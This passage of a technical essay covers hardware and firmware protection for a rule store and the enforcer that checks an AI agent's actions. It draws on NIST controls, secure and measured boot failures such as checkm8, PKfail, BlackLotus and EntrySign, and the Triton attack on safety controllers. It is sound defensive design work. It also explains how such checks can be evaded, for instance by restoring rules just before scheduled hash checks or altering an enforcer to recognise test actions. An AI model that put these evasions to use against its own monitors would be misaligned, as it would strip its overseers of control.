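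The write-protect pin passes the test only in some designs. On Renesas' chips it has no effect until software sets a bit in the status register, and Microchip's *Status Register Protection* describes the same arrangement. A board can therefore have its pin in the protecting position and still be unprotected. Some chips also have a faster mode that uses the pin as a fourth data line, and the pin gives no protection in that mode. If the designer connects the pin to an output of the main processor, which Renesas' description allows, a program can change the pin's voltage and then the settings. To resist remote tampering, the pin needs a voltage that no program on the machine controls, for example from a switch or a soldered wire.

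The lock that lasts until restart is harder to classify. No command can remove it, but losing power does, and many servers can be turned off and on remotely. Winbond acknowledges that after each restart there is a short gap before software sets the lock again. The protection then depends on the first program that runs. An intruder cannot use the gap if nobody can alter that program and it sets the lock before reading any outside data. But an intruder who can alter the program may be able to keep the lock off permanently.

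### The copy in working memory

SC-34, a control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, covers programs that nobody should be able to change. It requires an organisation to load and run the operating system, and any applications it chooses, from hardware-enforced read-only media, such as recordable CDs or one-time programmable memory. Rewritable memory is also acceptable if its contents are safe from the time of writing until the chip is installed, and if reliable hardware then prevents reprogramming.

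An AI operator could apply SC-34 to the enforcer's program as well as the rules, but the control is optional. CSF Tools' *SC-34* shows it in none of NIST's standard sets of controls, even the one for systems where a failure would do the most harm.

A program stored in protected memory can still be altered while it runs, because a computer usually first copies programs and data into working memory, which has to be writable for programs to run. An intruder who takes over a running enforcer can therefore alter its copy of the rules without changing the reference copy.

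The same gap exists inside the flash chips. Most of Renesas' chips keep two copies of the status register: a stored copy that survives a restart and a working copy that determines what the chip currently protects. One command changes only the working copy, which the next restart overwrites with the stored one. A program could use that command to lift the protection temporarily, and after the restart the settings would show no sign of the change.

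Some processors can run a program directly from the flash chip without making a second copy. The enforcer could also read each rule from the store's memory as needed. It would still need working memory for the proposed action, its intermediate results and the address of the rules. If an intruder changed that address, the enforcer would read a different set of rules, even though every protected bit was intact.

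An operator can regularly reload the running copy from the reference copy. If the enforcer restarts every ten minutes, an alteration made at a random moment lasts five minutes on average, long enough for an AI agent to take many actions. Reloading also doesn't fix the flaw that let an intruder alter the rules, so the intruder can use it again. If an automated attack takes two seconds and runs after every restart, the altered rules are in force for 598 of every 600 seconds. Reloading works much better against accidental changes and attacks that are hard to repeat.

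The reload has to include the enforcer's program as well as its rules. Something outside the enforcer, such as a hardware timer that cuts the power, should start the reload, because an altered program could otherwise skip it. A stricter version of SC-34 allows no writable storage that keeps its contents through a restart, so that malicious code has nowhere to survive.

An operator can also compare the running copy with the reference copy, usually by comparing hashes. This detects a change only if it is present during the check. An intruder who knows the schedule can restore the correct rules just before each check and change them again afterwards. Random timing makes this harder. The check should also run on separate hardware that reads the enforcer's memory directly instead of relying on the enforcer's own report. Even then, the comparison can't cover memory that changes during normal operation,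 because that memory has no fixed correct value.

Another NIST control, SC-36(1), compares several components and takes a vote. Suppose three enforcers judge each proposed action, and the action goes ahead only if at least two allow it. If an intruder has a 10% chance of taking over each one, independently of the others, the chance of controlling at least two is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

That is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single enforcer. However, three copies of the same program have the same bugs, so an attack that works on one will probably work on all of them, and the figure could be close to 10%. Different programs on different hardware would help, and NIST recommends such diversity elsewhere but warns that the added complexity can lead to mistakes. Whatever counts the votes also needs protection, because an intruder who controls it doesn't need to take over any of the enforcers.

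### Lifting the protection by hand

NIST's SC-51 control requires hardware write protection on firmware that the organisation selects. It also requires procedures for authorised people to "manually disable hardware write-protect" when they need to change the firmware, and to turn it back on before the system returns to operation. NIST doesn't explain the control further, and an organisation could meet it with any of several physical gates.

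A switch is the simplest option because it can directly change the voltage on the write-protect pin, but it is easy to leave in the wrong position. A jumper is a small removable connector that joins two contacts on the circuit board, and using it normally means opening the case. If updates can reach the device only through a removable cable, locking the cable in a safe blocks them. With proof of presence, a person presses a button physically connected to the device, and a chip checks for the press before allowing the change. This is convenient, but it relies on the chip's firmware and on no program being able to imitate the button.

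Chromebooks, the laptops that run Google's ChromeOS, have used most of these. The first program that runs on a Chromebook is stored in a read-only part of a flash chip, and it checks the next program before starting it (a form of secure boot). According to *Write protection*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind ChromeOS, even an intruder with direct write access to all the hardware in the machine could not change that first program, because the flash chip would reject the attempt.

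According to documentation by MrChromebox, an independent developer, models from 2012 to 2016 use a jumper, switch or screw to connect the write-protect pin to ground. The screw completes a circuit on the board, so removing it lifts the hardware lock. From 2017, a separate security chip controls the pin. On many of these machines, the user can lift the lock by opening the case and disconnecting the battery, or by attaching a special debugging cable without opening the case.

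Chromium's *Read-only firmware unlock on 2023+ devices* describes a proof of presence that Chromebooks from 2023 onwards also have. The user types a command and then presses the power button each time a message appears, which can take up to five minutes. Pressing at the wrong time may mean starting again. The delay makes sense because the same machines have a new check for altered firmware, which should protect them from someone with only brief access.

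When a chip replaces the screw, it can be set so that only the device's owner may lift the write protection, whereas anyone with a screwdriver can remove a screw. But the chip runs firmware written by Google, and a flaw in that firmware could defeat the protection. Google also planned to switch on the check for altered firmware through a remote update. That update made the machines safer, and Chromium says that nobody can remove the write protection without physical access. However, a buyer can confirm what a screw does by following the wires, which isn't possible with firmware.

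A Chromebook can also look protected when it isn't. Removing the screw only unlocks the protection settings, which the user then turns off with a command. Chromium's *Firmware / EC write protection* notes that the user can then put the screw back and the firmware will stay writable. On newer machines, the hardware lock returns at the next restart, but the software setting stays off if the user has disabled it. This is why SC-51's last step matters. For a rule store, the technician should read the settings back after the update, then try to write to the protected region and make sure the attempt fails. People also forget to turn the switch back. In the Triton attack on an industrial plant's safety controllers, a key switch left in the programming position helped the attackers.

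Google lets people lift the protection because it believes that buyers fully own their machines and should be able to install any software they like. Many AI operators would want the same control over their rule stores. But if a rule must also bind the operator, someone else has to control the gate.

### A switch, a signature or both

A signed remote update does not require a site visit, because the device checks a signature instead of relying on a person to flip a switch. An operator can also combine the two methods, so that the device accepts new rules only if they carry a valid signature and someone on site has flipped the switch.

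If signed updates can be installed remotely, a thief who steals the private key can rewrite the rules at every site within minutes. A physical switch without signature checks leaves no key to steal, but the device accepts whatever the person at the switch loads, including a forged file that an honest technician believes is genuine. If the device requires both a signature and the switch, the thief needs a valid signature and someone at every site to load the update. Technicians might do this unknowingly, because they have no reason to suspect a forged update that has a valid signature and comes through the usual channel.

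The gate would still slow the attack to the pace of the site visits, which gives the key's owner time to notice. It would protect better if the technicians could check the update against information that arrived by another route. NIST's SC-37 covers these out-of-band channels, which include separate networks and the post. For example, the people who wrote the rules could read the update's hash to a technician by telephone, and the technician could compare it with the hash on the store's own display.

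A signature also stays valid after the rules it covers are out of date. If version 4 closes a loophole in version 3, an intruder might send version 3 again with its genuine signature. The device therefore has to record the latest version it has accepted and reject any older one. One-time fuses suit this well, because the device can blow one per update and the count can never go down.

An insider is more dangerous if one person can approve a change alone, as someone apparently could when Grok's prompt changed. With M-of-N approval, the device stores the public keys of N people and accepts an update only if at least M of them have signed it. In a three-of-five scheme, two dishonest people cannot change the rules by themselves, and updates are still possible if two people lose their keys.

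Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each of the five keys has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least three is about 0.12%. Suppose also that each person can respond within an hour 80% of the time. The chance of getting three signatures in that hour is then about 94%, compared with 80% when relying on a single person and 33% when all five must sign.

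These figures are optimistic because the key holders are rarely independent. They may work for the same manager, use the same kind of computer or sign whatever a colleague has already signed. If all five read the proposed rules on one compromised system, it could show them a harmless text while they sign something else. Choosing key holders from different organisations would reduce some of these risks but would probably slow urgent approvals.

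The gate can have a switch that needs two keys held by different people, so a dishonest technician needs an accomplice to open it. If the update also needs three signatures from people elsewhere, an insider has to recruit or deceive people in both groups.

### Urgent repairs and lasting mistakes

Physical gates are expensive when there are many of them. As an illustration, take an operator with 200 sites who sends two people to each site for one hour per update:

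200 sites × 2 people × 1 hour = 400 person-hours

Each update would take 400 person-hours before travel, or 1,600 if travel takes each person another three hours per site. Without travel, one pair working eight hours a day would need 25 working days to visit every site, while twenty pairs could finish in ten hours. Monthly updates would take 4,800 person-hours a year before travel, or two to three full-time jobs. An operator with a single data centre and one rule store could do each update in two person-hours.

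The delay may matter more than the cost. If someone finds a way around a rule, the last site in the 25-day schedule remains exposed for all 25 days. NIST's SI-2 requires organisations to install security updates within a time limit that they set themselves. An operator with a two-day limit cannot rely on physically gated updates that take 25 days to reach every site. It would need more technicians, fewer rule stores or a faster way to respond.

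A remote update can also spread a mistake to 200 sites before anyone notices, while a technician who visits the sites one by one may discover it at the first. An operator can get the same benefit by releasing a remote update to a few sites at a time, but someone in a hurry can skip that precaution. With a physical gate, a mistake takes just as long to remove as it took to install. SI-2 also calls for testing before installation, which matters more when every correction requires another visit.

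Operators may be able to keep the gate and still respond quickly if the network can add restrictions but never remove them. The enforcer would apply the stored rules together with any temporary prohibitions that arrive in signed messages. If a flaw appeared, the operator could forbid the dangerous action everywhere within minutes and put the corrected rule into the stores at the next visit. The scheme described earlier, in which an agent can add to a fixed set of rules but not weaken it, works in much the same way. Someone who stole the signing key could forbid every action and stop the AI from working, but could not permit anything that the store forbids.

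This only helps when the existing rules are too loose. If the stored rules forbid something users urgently need, such as access to a replacement for a failed service, a technician still has to go to each site. The temporary prohibitions are also less protected than the main rules, because they are in the enforcer's working memory, where an intruder who takes over the enforcer can delete them.

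## What does secure boot add, and how has it failed?

A rule store can send correct rules to an enforcer that is running the wrong program. Reloading the enforcer helps only if the machine starts from the protected copy, and something has to check that before the program runs. Secure boot makes this check at start-up by letting each program run only if it carries an authorised signature. Phones and Windows PCs have used secure boot for more than a decade, so its failures are well documented.

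### From fixed code to a running program

The first code to run sits in mask ROM. Apple keeps the public key for the next check there too, but other chipmakers want many customers to use the same chip, each with its own key, so they leave the key out of the ROM and let the customer write its hash into fuses. Start-up on such a chip takes five steps:

1. The processor runs the code in ROM.
2. The ROM code reads the next program (the boot loader), its signature and the customer's public key from flash memory.
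3. It computes the hash of the key and compares it with the hash in the fuses. If someone has swapped the key, the hashes differ and start-up stops.
4. It uses the key to check the signature, and compares the boot loader's version number with the lowest version that the device still accepts.
5. The boot loader runs and checks the operating system in the same way. The operating system can then check the programs it starts.

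Storing a hash saves fuses, because a hash needs 256 bits while a common type of public key needs 2,048 or more. NIST describes both arrangements in the 2017 draft of its *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193). The draft calls the component at the start of the chain a root of trust. Everyone has to assume it works, because "its misbehavior cannot be detected". If the ROM code skipped the signature check, an altered boot loader could run, skip all the later checks and report that everything was in order.

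The version check in step 4 blocks old releases of a program, just as it would block old rules. A device that counts versions by blowing fuses will eventually run out of them. With 32 fuses, a maker that raised the minimum allowed version every month would run out in under three years. If it raised the minimum only to block dangerous releases, and did so twice a year, the fuses would last 16 years.

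Raising the minimum version also removes a way to recover from a bad update. NIST points out that returning to an earlier version can get a device working again when the new one fails, although an attacker can also use this to restore a flawed version. A careful design therefore blows the fuse only after the new version has started successfully. Until then, the device can allow a return to the old version if someone is physically present, which a rule store's physical gate could confirm.

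### Recording what ran

Secure boot allows or blocks each program, but it gives people elsewhere no evidence of what the machine is running. Measured boot supplies that evidence. Before a program starts, the previous program computes its hash and sends the hash to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and such measurements. (Some computers do the TPM's work in firmware instead.) The TPM has a register that starts at zero, and it combines each new hash with what the register already holds:

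new value = H(old value, hash of the program)

Here H is the hash function. After a boot loader B, an operating system O and an enforcer E have started, the register contains

R = H(H(H(0, H(B)), H(O)), H(E))

Changing any of the three programs or their order changes R. An altered program can add more hashes while running, but it cannot remove its own hash, and the register returns to zero only when the machine restarts. The TPM can sign R with a private key that stays inside the chip, and a monitoring machine can compare R with the reference value for the approved programs. NIST (2011) drafted guidance on measuring and reporting changes to PC firmware and its settings. According to TianoCore, an open-source firmware project, the industry body behind the TPM has since developed a standard model for reference values.

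Measured boot is more reliable than an enforcer's report on itself, because an earlier program computes the hash and the TPM signs the result. However, R does not change if an intruder takes over the enforcer an hour after start-up.

An intruder might also send the monitor an old report. Normally the monitor prevents this by sending a random number for the TPM to sign along with R. It can't do so if the only connection is a one-way link from the enforcer, so the TPM would have to include a counter or clock reading instead. The monitor would treat a missing or repeated value as a fault.

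Measurement alone doesn't stop an altered program, but the TPM can withhold a stored key unless R has the expected value. If the AI's tools accept commands only from a holder of that key, an altered enforcer can start but can't operate the tools. Each legitimate update to a measured program also changes R, so the operator has the extra work of approving the new value.

### Protecting, detecting and recovering

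NIST published the final version of SP 800-193 in 2018. Its guidelines apply to far more than the main processor, because a single computer may contain tens or hundreds of small controllers with their own firmware. They cover protection against unauthorised changes, detection of changes that happen anyway, and recovery from attacks. The draft calls a platform "protected", "recoverable" or "resilient" depending on which of these its critical devices provide. AMI, a firmware supplier, lists the same three levels for the final version.

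Under the draft, an attack that corrupts the running firmware must not, by itself, also defeat the detector or make the firmware unrecoverable. An enforcer should therefore not keep its only backup, or the program that restores the backup, in storage that the running enforcer can write to.

Recovery can also cause problems even when it works as designed. NIST warns that if a device keeps reinstalling a flawed version of its firmware, it can be attacked and recovered repeatedly. Overwriting the altered firmware may also destroy evidence of how the attack worked, so the draft recommends keeping a copy where practical.

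The draft lets a device treat its settings as "known good" if it has used them in a successful restart. This makes sense for a disk controller, because bad settings often stop the machine from starting, but it doesn't carry over to safety rules. An enforcer with a rule that permits everything would still start normally. For safety rules, the backup has to be a version that people approved, even if a later one has started without trouble.

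NIST also allows a simple device to rely on a more capable one for detection and recovery. A rule store behind a diode could send an enforcer fresh copies of its firmware, but another component on the enforcer's side would have to check the installed firmware and replace it.

### Rules as the last link

NIST encourages manufacturers to continue the chain of checks from the firmware through the operating system. An AI operator could extend it further by having the operating system check the enforcer's signature before starting it, and having the enforcer check the rule file's signature and version before accepting any requests from the AI.

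How well the guidelines protect the rules depends on whether the rules are part of the enforcer's program or a separate file. NIST treats data written into a program as part of the program, so rules written into the enforcer get the full protection for code, including a signature check on every update. But every change to a rule then requires a new release of the enforcer.

A separate rule file would count as "critical data", NIST's term for settings and policies that a device needs to stay secure. NIST's draft requires an administrator to authorise changes to critical data and the device to confirm that the new data is well-formed, but cryptographic authentication is optional. An operator who wants signed rule files therefore has to ask for more than the draft requires.

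Keeping the rules in a separate file does allow separate keys. The enforcer's signed program can contain a public key used only for rules, so that the people who approve rules cannot replace the enforcer. Someone who stole the matching private key could not replace the enforcer either, but could still sign a rule that permits everything, so the physical gate and the requirement for several signatures are still useful.

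The enforcer also needs a safe response when the rule file fails its check. It could block every action until someone repairs the file, or load a strict default that allows, say, reading documents but not sending or deleting them. NIST requires a device to protect its factory defaults at least as well as its code. With either response, an intruder who damages the rule file can stop the AI from working but gains no permissions.

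### A flaw in the fixed code

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a working attack on the ROM code in Apple's A5 to A11 chips. It exploited a common programming error in which code keeps using memory after releasing it. The flaw affected every iPhone generation from the 4S to the X, along with some iPads, watches and other devices. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, knew of no practical fix. Because the code was read-only, the only sure remedy was to replace the device.

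Checkm8 did limited damage because it could not be used remotely and its changes did not survive a restart. An attacker needed to have the phone in hand and connect it to a computer. A similar flaw in a locked-up rule store would mainly help people who could already get into the room.

Moving to a newer chip protected users from checkm8, but not from every ROM flaw. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) urged journalists, activists and politicians to move to an iPhone with an A12 chip or later, which checkm8 did not affect. In June 2026, researchers at Paradigm Shift disclosed usbliter8, a different ROM flaw in the A12 and A13. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* attributes it to a hardware fault combined with a wrong setting in the ROM code. Like checkm8, it requires physical access. The affected phones include the iPhone 11. TechSpot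 notes that this model will receive software updates for at least another year, but those updates cannot correct the ROM.

The 2019 advice was sound given what was publicly known, but it shows how long a flaw in fixed code can stay hidden. The best protection is to put as little in ROM as possible. The code that checks the first signature has to be in ROM, but the enforcer and the rules can be stored in memory that someone at the physical gate can correct.

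### Test keys in finished products

On most PCs the secure boot keys are in rewritable memory, arranged in a hierarchy. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes four levels of keys and lists:

- The Platform Key is at the top and usually belongs to the hardware manufacturer.
- Key Enrollment Keys come next. Microsoft and the manufacturer may each have one, and the holder of any of them can change the two lists below.
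- The allowed list identifies the software that may run before the operating system.
- The revocation list identifies software that the PC must reject, even if it has a genuine signature.

Whoever holds the private half of the Platform Key can therefore control everything beneath it. In 2024 Binarly, a firmware security company, reported that hundreds of products had a Platform Key that AMI had generated for testing and labeled "DO NOT TRUST". AMI had probably put the key in its sample firmware and expected PC makers to replace it. The private half of one such key leaked in 2023, and Binarly (2025) says the leak put millions of devices at risk. Binarly named the problem PKfail.

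The companies had plenty of time to notice the problem. According to Techzine, it had been on record as a vulnerability since 2016, and users had asked online why their computers contained a key with that label. Candid.Technology reports that the affected firmware releases ran from May 2012 to June 2024, and that more than 10% of the firmware images in Binarly's collection used an untrusted key. The collection holds tens of thousands of images, but the share of computers in use that are affected may differ, since some models sell far more than others.

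PKfail is closer to remote tampering than checkm8 is, because an attacker needs the leaked key and administrator rights on the PC but not physical access to it. CERT/CC recommends installing the manufacturer's latest firmware and points to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the test key. This repair is possible because the key is in rewritable memory. Binarly notes that another kind of PC key has its hash stored in fuses, which can't easily be updated. If the test keys had been stored that way, many owners might have needed new hardware.

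A rule store could arrive with the same fault. Before it goes into service, the technician should compare the hash of its public key with a value the key's owner supplied separately. The label would have identified these test keys, but another unsuitable key might not have one.

### Old programs with genuine signatures

BlackLotus is a bootkit, a malicious program that runs before the operating system. In March 2023 the security company ESET confirmed that it could bypass secure boot on fully updated Windows PCs. It relied on a flaw in Windows boot loaders that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. The fix gave each PC a corrected boot loader, but PCs still accepted the flawed ones because they had genuine signatures and Microsoft had not put them on the revocation list. ESET called BlackLotus the first publicly known use of the flaw in real attacks.

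Revocation is slow because it can break working computers. PCs and old recovery disks that rely on a revoked boot loader will not start. ESET's analysis on WeLiveSecurity (2023) confirmed that the vulnerable boot loaders used by BlackLotus were still not on the revocation list 14 months after the flaw was fixed. Binarly's *From Trust to Trouble* records that they were added later, although the sellers of BlackLotus had claimed that revocation was impossible because the flaw affected hundreds of boot loaders still in use.

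The revocation list identifies flawed boot loaders by their hashes, so blocking 300 files takes 300 entries. A version counter can block every earlier release with a single change, provided the maker numbers releases consistently. Rule files suit a counter well, because there is normally one current version and no reason to keep using an old one. The enforcer could raise the minimum version it accepts after successfully loading each update. This would close the gap that BlackLotus used, at least for the rules. Blocking old versions of the enforcer's program would require a separate counter.

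### A signature check that accepted forgeries

Microcode is a layer of instructions inside a processor that controls how it carries out a program's commands. AMD can fix mistakes in it with an update, which the processor accepts only after checking a signature. In early 2025 Google and AMD disclosed a flaw in this check that had let Google's researchers load microcode AMD had never approved. The researchers named the flaw EntrySign.

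A secure signature needs a hash function that prevents anyone from constructing a second file with the same hash. AMD instead used a message authentication code, according to Google's explanation, quoted by Openwall (2025). Such codes are meant for people who share a secret key, and they don't necessarily provide this guarantee. According to TechSpot, AMD had taken its key from a public example in NIST's documentation and used it since the first generation of its Zen processors.

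Early reports listed AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors as affected, and Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) adds Zen 5. An attacker needs administrator rights on the machine, which an intruder may be able to gain over a network. A complete fix requires new firmware from the computer's manufacturer, not just an operating system update. News of the flaw came out before the planned disclosure. TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* reports that a Google researcher noticed in January that Asus had mentioned the patch on a public page.

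AMD could not have prevented any of this by guarding its private signing key perfectly or by requiring three out of five people to sign each update, because the fault was in how the processor checked signatures. For a rule store, the signature-checking code should get as much outside review as the arrangements for the keys, and it should use a standard signature method without replacing any of its parts.

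### When Microsoft's certificates expired

Microsoft issued its main secure boot certificates in 2011. A certificate combines a public key with its owner's name and an expiry date. Notebookcheck lists three that expired in 2026. The certificate for changing the allowed and revocation lists expired on 24 June, one covering other companies' boot software on 27 June, and the one for the Windows boot loader on 19 October.

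In January, Microsoft had begun sending out replacement certificates, dated 2023, through Windows Update. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) quotes Nuno Costa, a Microsoft director, calling the update "one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts across the Windows ecosystem". Most PC owners didn't have to do anything. Some PCs first needed new firmware from the manufacturer, and those running versions of Windows that no longer get updates didn't receive the new certificates unless their owners had joined an extended support programme.

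PCs without the new certificates still started but no longer received patches for their boot software, according to Maldonado (2026), writing on 24 October in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*. WindowsForum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026) gave the same account a week later. The old boot loader still passes its check because the expiry did not cancel existing signatures.

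These PCs lose the ability to change what they trust. They cannot receive new entries for the revocation list, so if someone finds another flaw like the one behind BlackLotus, Microsoft has no ordinary way to make them reject the affected boot loaders. The harm would appear only after such a discovery, so the fact that PCs kept starting normally is weak evidence that the missing certificates don't matter.

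Owners may not realise that their PC is affected. Help Net Security's *Windows Security app gets Secure Boot certificate status indicators* (2026) describes coloured badges that Microsoft added to show the state of the certificates. The badges are off by default on servers and company-managed PCs. On other PCs, an administrator can dismiss a red warning by choosing "I accept the risks, don't remind me". This turns the badge green, so a green badge does not always mean that the PC has the new certificates.

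Supported PCs that get updates directly from Microsoft may lose access to Windows Update unless they install certain security updates by 17 May or 19 June 2027, according to WindowsForum's *Windows Update Certificate Expiry in 2027* (2026). A PC kept in storage past its deadline might then be unable to fetch its missing secure boot certificates automatically.

The same problem is harder to solve for a rule store, because its isolation also blocks automatic replacements. Its designers have to plan from the start how to change the key it trusts. They could store a second public key in the device and keep the matching private key offline until it is needed, or let a technician replace the keys through the physical gate. NIST allows a device to update its keys through a signed update or with a person present, but warns that changeable keys are easier to tamper with. Keeping the gate closed between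 updates reduces that risk.

The designers also have to decide what happens if nobody replaces the key in time. An enforcer that rejected its rules on the expiry date would stop the AI, and an intruder who could set its clock forward could cause this at will. It seems better for the enforcer to keep applying the existing rules and raise an alarm. Windows PCs did roughly this, but many had no visible alarm.

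### What a valid signature shows about a rule

BlackLotus used unaltered boot loaders that Microsoft had signed, but they were unsafe. Similarly, a signature on a rule file shows that a key holder approved it, not that the rules are right. Suppose an operator wants to stop an AI from deleting backups, but the rule's author names the wrong folder. The file has a valid signature, a new version number and the correct format, so it passes every check, and the enforcer protects the wrong folder until somebody notices.

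TianoCore's *Understanding UEFI Secure Boot Chain* relates secure boot to the Clark-Wilson model, an integrity policy from 1987. The model requires a procedure that reliably verifies that protected data is in a valid state. For a boot loader, a signature check comes close to meeting this requirement if "valid" means unchanged since the maker approved it. But the validity of a safety rule depends on what it allows and forbids, which a signature check does not test. The people responsible should therefore run the rules against sample actions before signing them, including some that the enforcer must block and some that it must allow. These tests will still miss cases that nobody thought to include.

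The signature check also ends once the program is running. To protect critical firmware after that point, NIST's draft requires that other software either cannot modify the firmware in memory or does not start until the firmware has finished its work. A boot loader can meet the second condition, but an enforcer can't because it has to keep working for as long as the AI does.

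## How well have these measures protected safety controllers in industry?

Refineries, chemical works and power stations already have computers that must apply fixed limits for as long as the plant runs. These safety controllers read sensors and shut the process down when a reading crosses a limit. They are separate from the ordinary controllers that run the pumps and valves, so they can stop the plant even when an ordinary controller fails. For example, if a tank can safely hold 10 bar of pressure, the ordinary controller might keep it at 7, and the safety controller would cut off the supply at 9, whatever the ordinary controller was doing.

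Safety controllers are the closest working precedent for an enforcer that checks an AI's actions against protected rules. The ordinary controller corresponds to the AI, and the pressure limit to a safety rule. The comparison is limited because checking whether one number is larger than another is much easier than judging an AI's command. But remote tampering threatens safety controllers too, and engineers have protected them with physical switches, read-only memory and signed programs.

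CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis of malware built to attack safety controllers, notes that these controllers often have several main processors and check themselves for faults. They are also designed to fail predictably. These features work well against worn-out parts and random errors, but much less well against tampering, because the processors all run the same program.

### What the US nuclear regulator recommends

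The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's reactors, and its staff have written detailed guidance on protecting digital safety systems. The NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2007), also known as DI&C-ISG-04, deals with control rooms where screens and keyboards replace separate dials and switches. A reactor has several duplicate sets of safety equipment, called divisions, and the guidance covers the data that passes between divisions or between a division and ordinary equipment. Its main recommendations are:

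- A division should be able to do its job without any information from outside, except where several divisions vote on whether to act.
- Each division must protect itself from bad data, without relying on the sender to behave correctly.
- A separate processor should handle communications and leave incoming data in a shared memory. The safety processor reads the data from there, and must still finish its work on time if it can't get them.
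- The safety processor should use only messages in a format fixed in advance, and no message should be able to make it jump to different instructions.

An AI enforcer could follow most of this. The fixed message format would be the hardest part, since an AI agent may propose any command or program it can write.

Under the guidance, the safety software itself also "should be protected from alteration while the safety division is in operation". The NRC wants either physical disconnection of the maintenance equipment or a hardwired interlock, a circuit that blocks an action unless some condition holds. Nobody should be able to send new instructions to a safety processor unless its safety functions are bypassed or out of service. Updating a division therefore means taking it out of action while the others protect the reactor. An AI operator with several enforcers could update them in turn, but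 an operator with only one would have to stop the AI during an update.

A maintenance workstation should also be physically unable to change more than one division at a time. If an engineer loads a faulty program, or an intruder takes over the workstation, the change reaches only one division until someone moves a cable or turns a key. The gated updates described earlier slow the spread of mistakes between sites in the same way, but here the divisions are cabinets in one building and the delay is short.

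The guidance is less strict about settings than about programs. A workstation may change a division's limits and other settings while the division is running, provided the changes go through the communications processor and the shared memory. An AI's rule file could be treated as settings and get the weaker protection, as it could under NIST's guidelines. But raising a pressure limit from 9 to 90 disables the protection as thoroughly as rewriting the program. An operator who borrows the NRC's approach should therefore apply its software provisions to the rules as well.

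All of this is guidance, so a licence applicant can propose another acceptable method. The NRC also softened the wording before publication. An NRC draft from July, *Highly Integrated Control Rooms* (2007), used "must" for the ban on changes during operation, but the version issued in September used "should".

DI&C-ISG-04 accepts two-way communication between safety equipment and other equipment, as long as the restrictions are met. Regulatory Guide 5.71, the NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), covers one-way flow. It helps plant owners comply with a regulation that requires "high assurance" of adequate protection against cyber attacks. The NRC announced a revised version in *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023).

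The case for a one-way link is simple when the link carries data out of the safety system. *Directional Network Link*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of defensive techniques, D3FEND, describes using data diodes to separate control systems from safety systems, so that people can view information from the safety system but cannot modify it. The same kind of link protects a rule store in the same way, although it sends out rules instead of readings.

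### A key that breaks the circuit

Two controllers with identical front-panel key switches can have very different protection. In one design, turning the key to "run" physically breaks the circuit that carries changes. In the other, it alters a voltage, and the controller's program blocks changes when the voltage indicates "run".

DI&C-ISG-04 accepts the first design for restricting a workstation and calls disconnection by software "not acceptable". It also allows a small logic circuit, an AND gate, in place of a mechanical break. The gate has one input for the data and one for the switch, and each is either 0 or 1:

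output = data × switch

When the switch input is 0, the output is 0 regardless of the data. The gate runs no program, so even an intruder who controlled every computer in the plant could not get a 1 through it.

The software version amounts to a line in the program such as "if the key is at run, reject the change". It works against ordinary mistakes and against an intruder who can only send messages. But an intruder who can alter the program another way can remove that line. The key would still turn and the panel would still show its position correctly, but the position would have no effect. A write-protect pin has the same weakness if a program controls it instead of a wired switch.

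In the first design, the NRC still allows software to log the switch position or help the equipment handle the broken connection, because neither task affects whether data can pass.

### The Triton attack

In mid-November 2017 the industrial security company Dragos discovered malware deployed against at least one victim in the Middle East. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) identifies the target as Schneider Electric's Triconex line of safety controllers. The malware is now usually called Triton, though Dragos named it Trisis and the US government named it HatMan. Earlier malware had attacked industrial equipment, but CISA described the ability to take remote control of a safety system as "nearly unprecedented".

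The controllers, which are Tricon models, have a key switch whose positions include RUN, REMOTE and PROGRAM. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), the first report from the US government's response team for industrial systems, explains that nobody can program a Tricon while the key is at RUN or REMOTE. The malware needed the key at PROGRAM and access to the safety network, according to a government advisory reproduced in GCVE's *ICSA-18-107-02*. Any controller the attackers infected must therefore have had its key at PROGRAM at the time.

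This doesn't have to mean that somebody forgot the key. ICS-CERT pointed out that conditions in many plants keep changing, that engineers may need to reprogram the safety system fairly often, and that the key can rarely stay at RUN permanently. An engineer who expects to make another change the next day has a reason not to turn the key back.

The attackers took over a computer on the safety network and used it to load a malicious program into the controller. The program exploited a firmware flaw to gain more privileges, then added code to the copy of the firmware in working memory. The attackers could then send messages over the network to read and change the controller's memory and run their own programs on it.

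Early accounts differed on whether there was a flaw. Dragos wrote in December 2017 that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products. CISA's February 2019 report identified a previously unknown flaw in firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4. CISA's account is more convincing because it drew on Schneider's knowledge and on tests of the malware.

The intrusion was discovered because the malware "tripped the safety systems and was noticed", according to Emily Miller of the security company Mocana, whom Kovacs quotes in SecurityWeek. A trip is a safety shutdown. In tests that CISA describes, more than one attempt to load the malicious program made at least one of the controller's main processors fault, and a fault of this kind may have caused the trip. The controller's fail-safe response to faults therefore helped expose the attack, but no mechanism intended to detect tampering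 did. Miller warned that the attackers might learn from their mistakes.

Nobody knows for certain what the attackers planned to do next. Disabling a safety controller does not by itself cause an accident, because the controller doesn't run the process. But if the ordinary controls also fail or are attacked, there may be nothing left to shut the plant down. CISA thought it very likely that the attackers had developed another tool to attack the ordinary controls, though none was known by 2019.

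A disabled AI enforcer would be similarly hard to notice, because the AI might go months without proposing anything the enforcer should block. Operators could reduce this risk by regularly submitting a harmless test action that the rules forbid and checking that the enforcer refuses it. This would catch an enforcer that someone had switched off, but not one altered to recognise the tests.

### Whether the key still mattered

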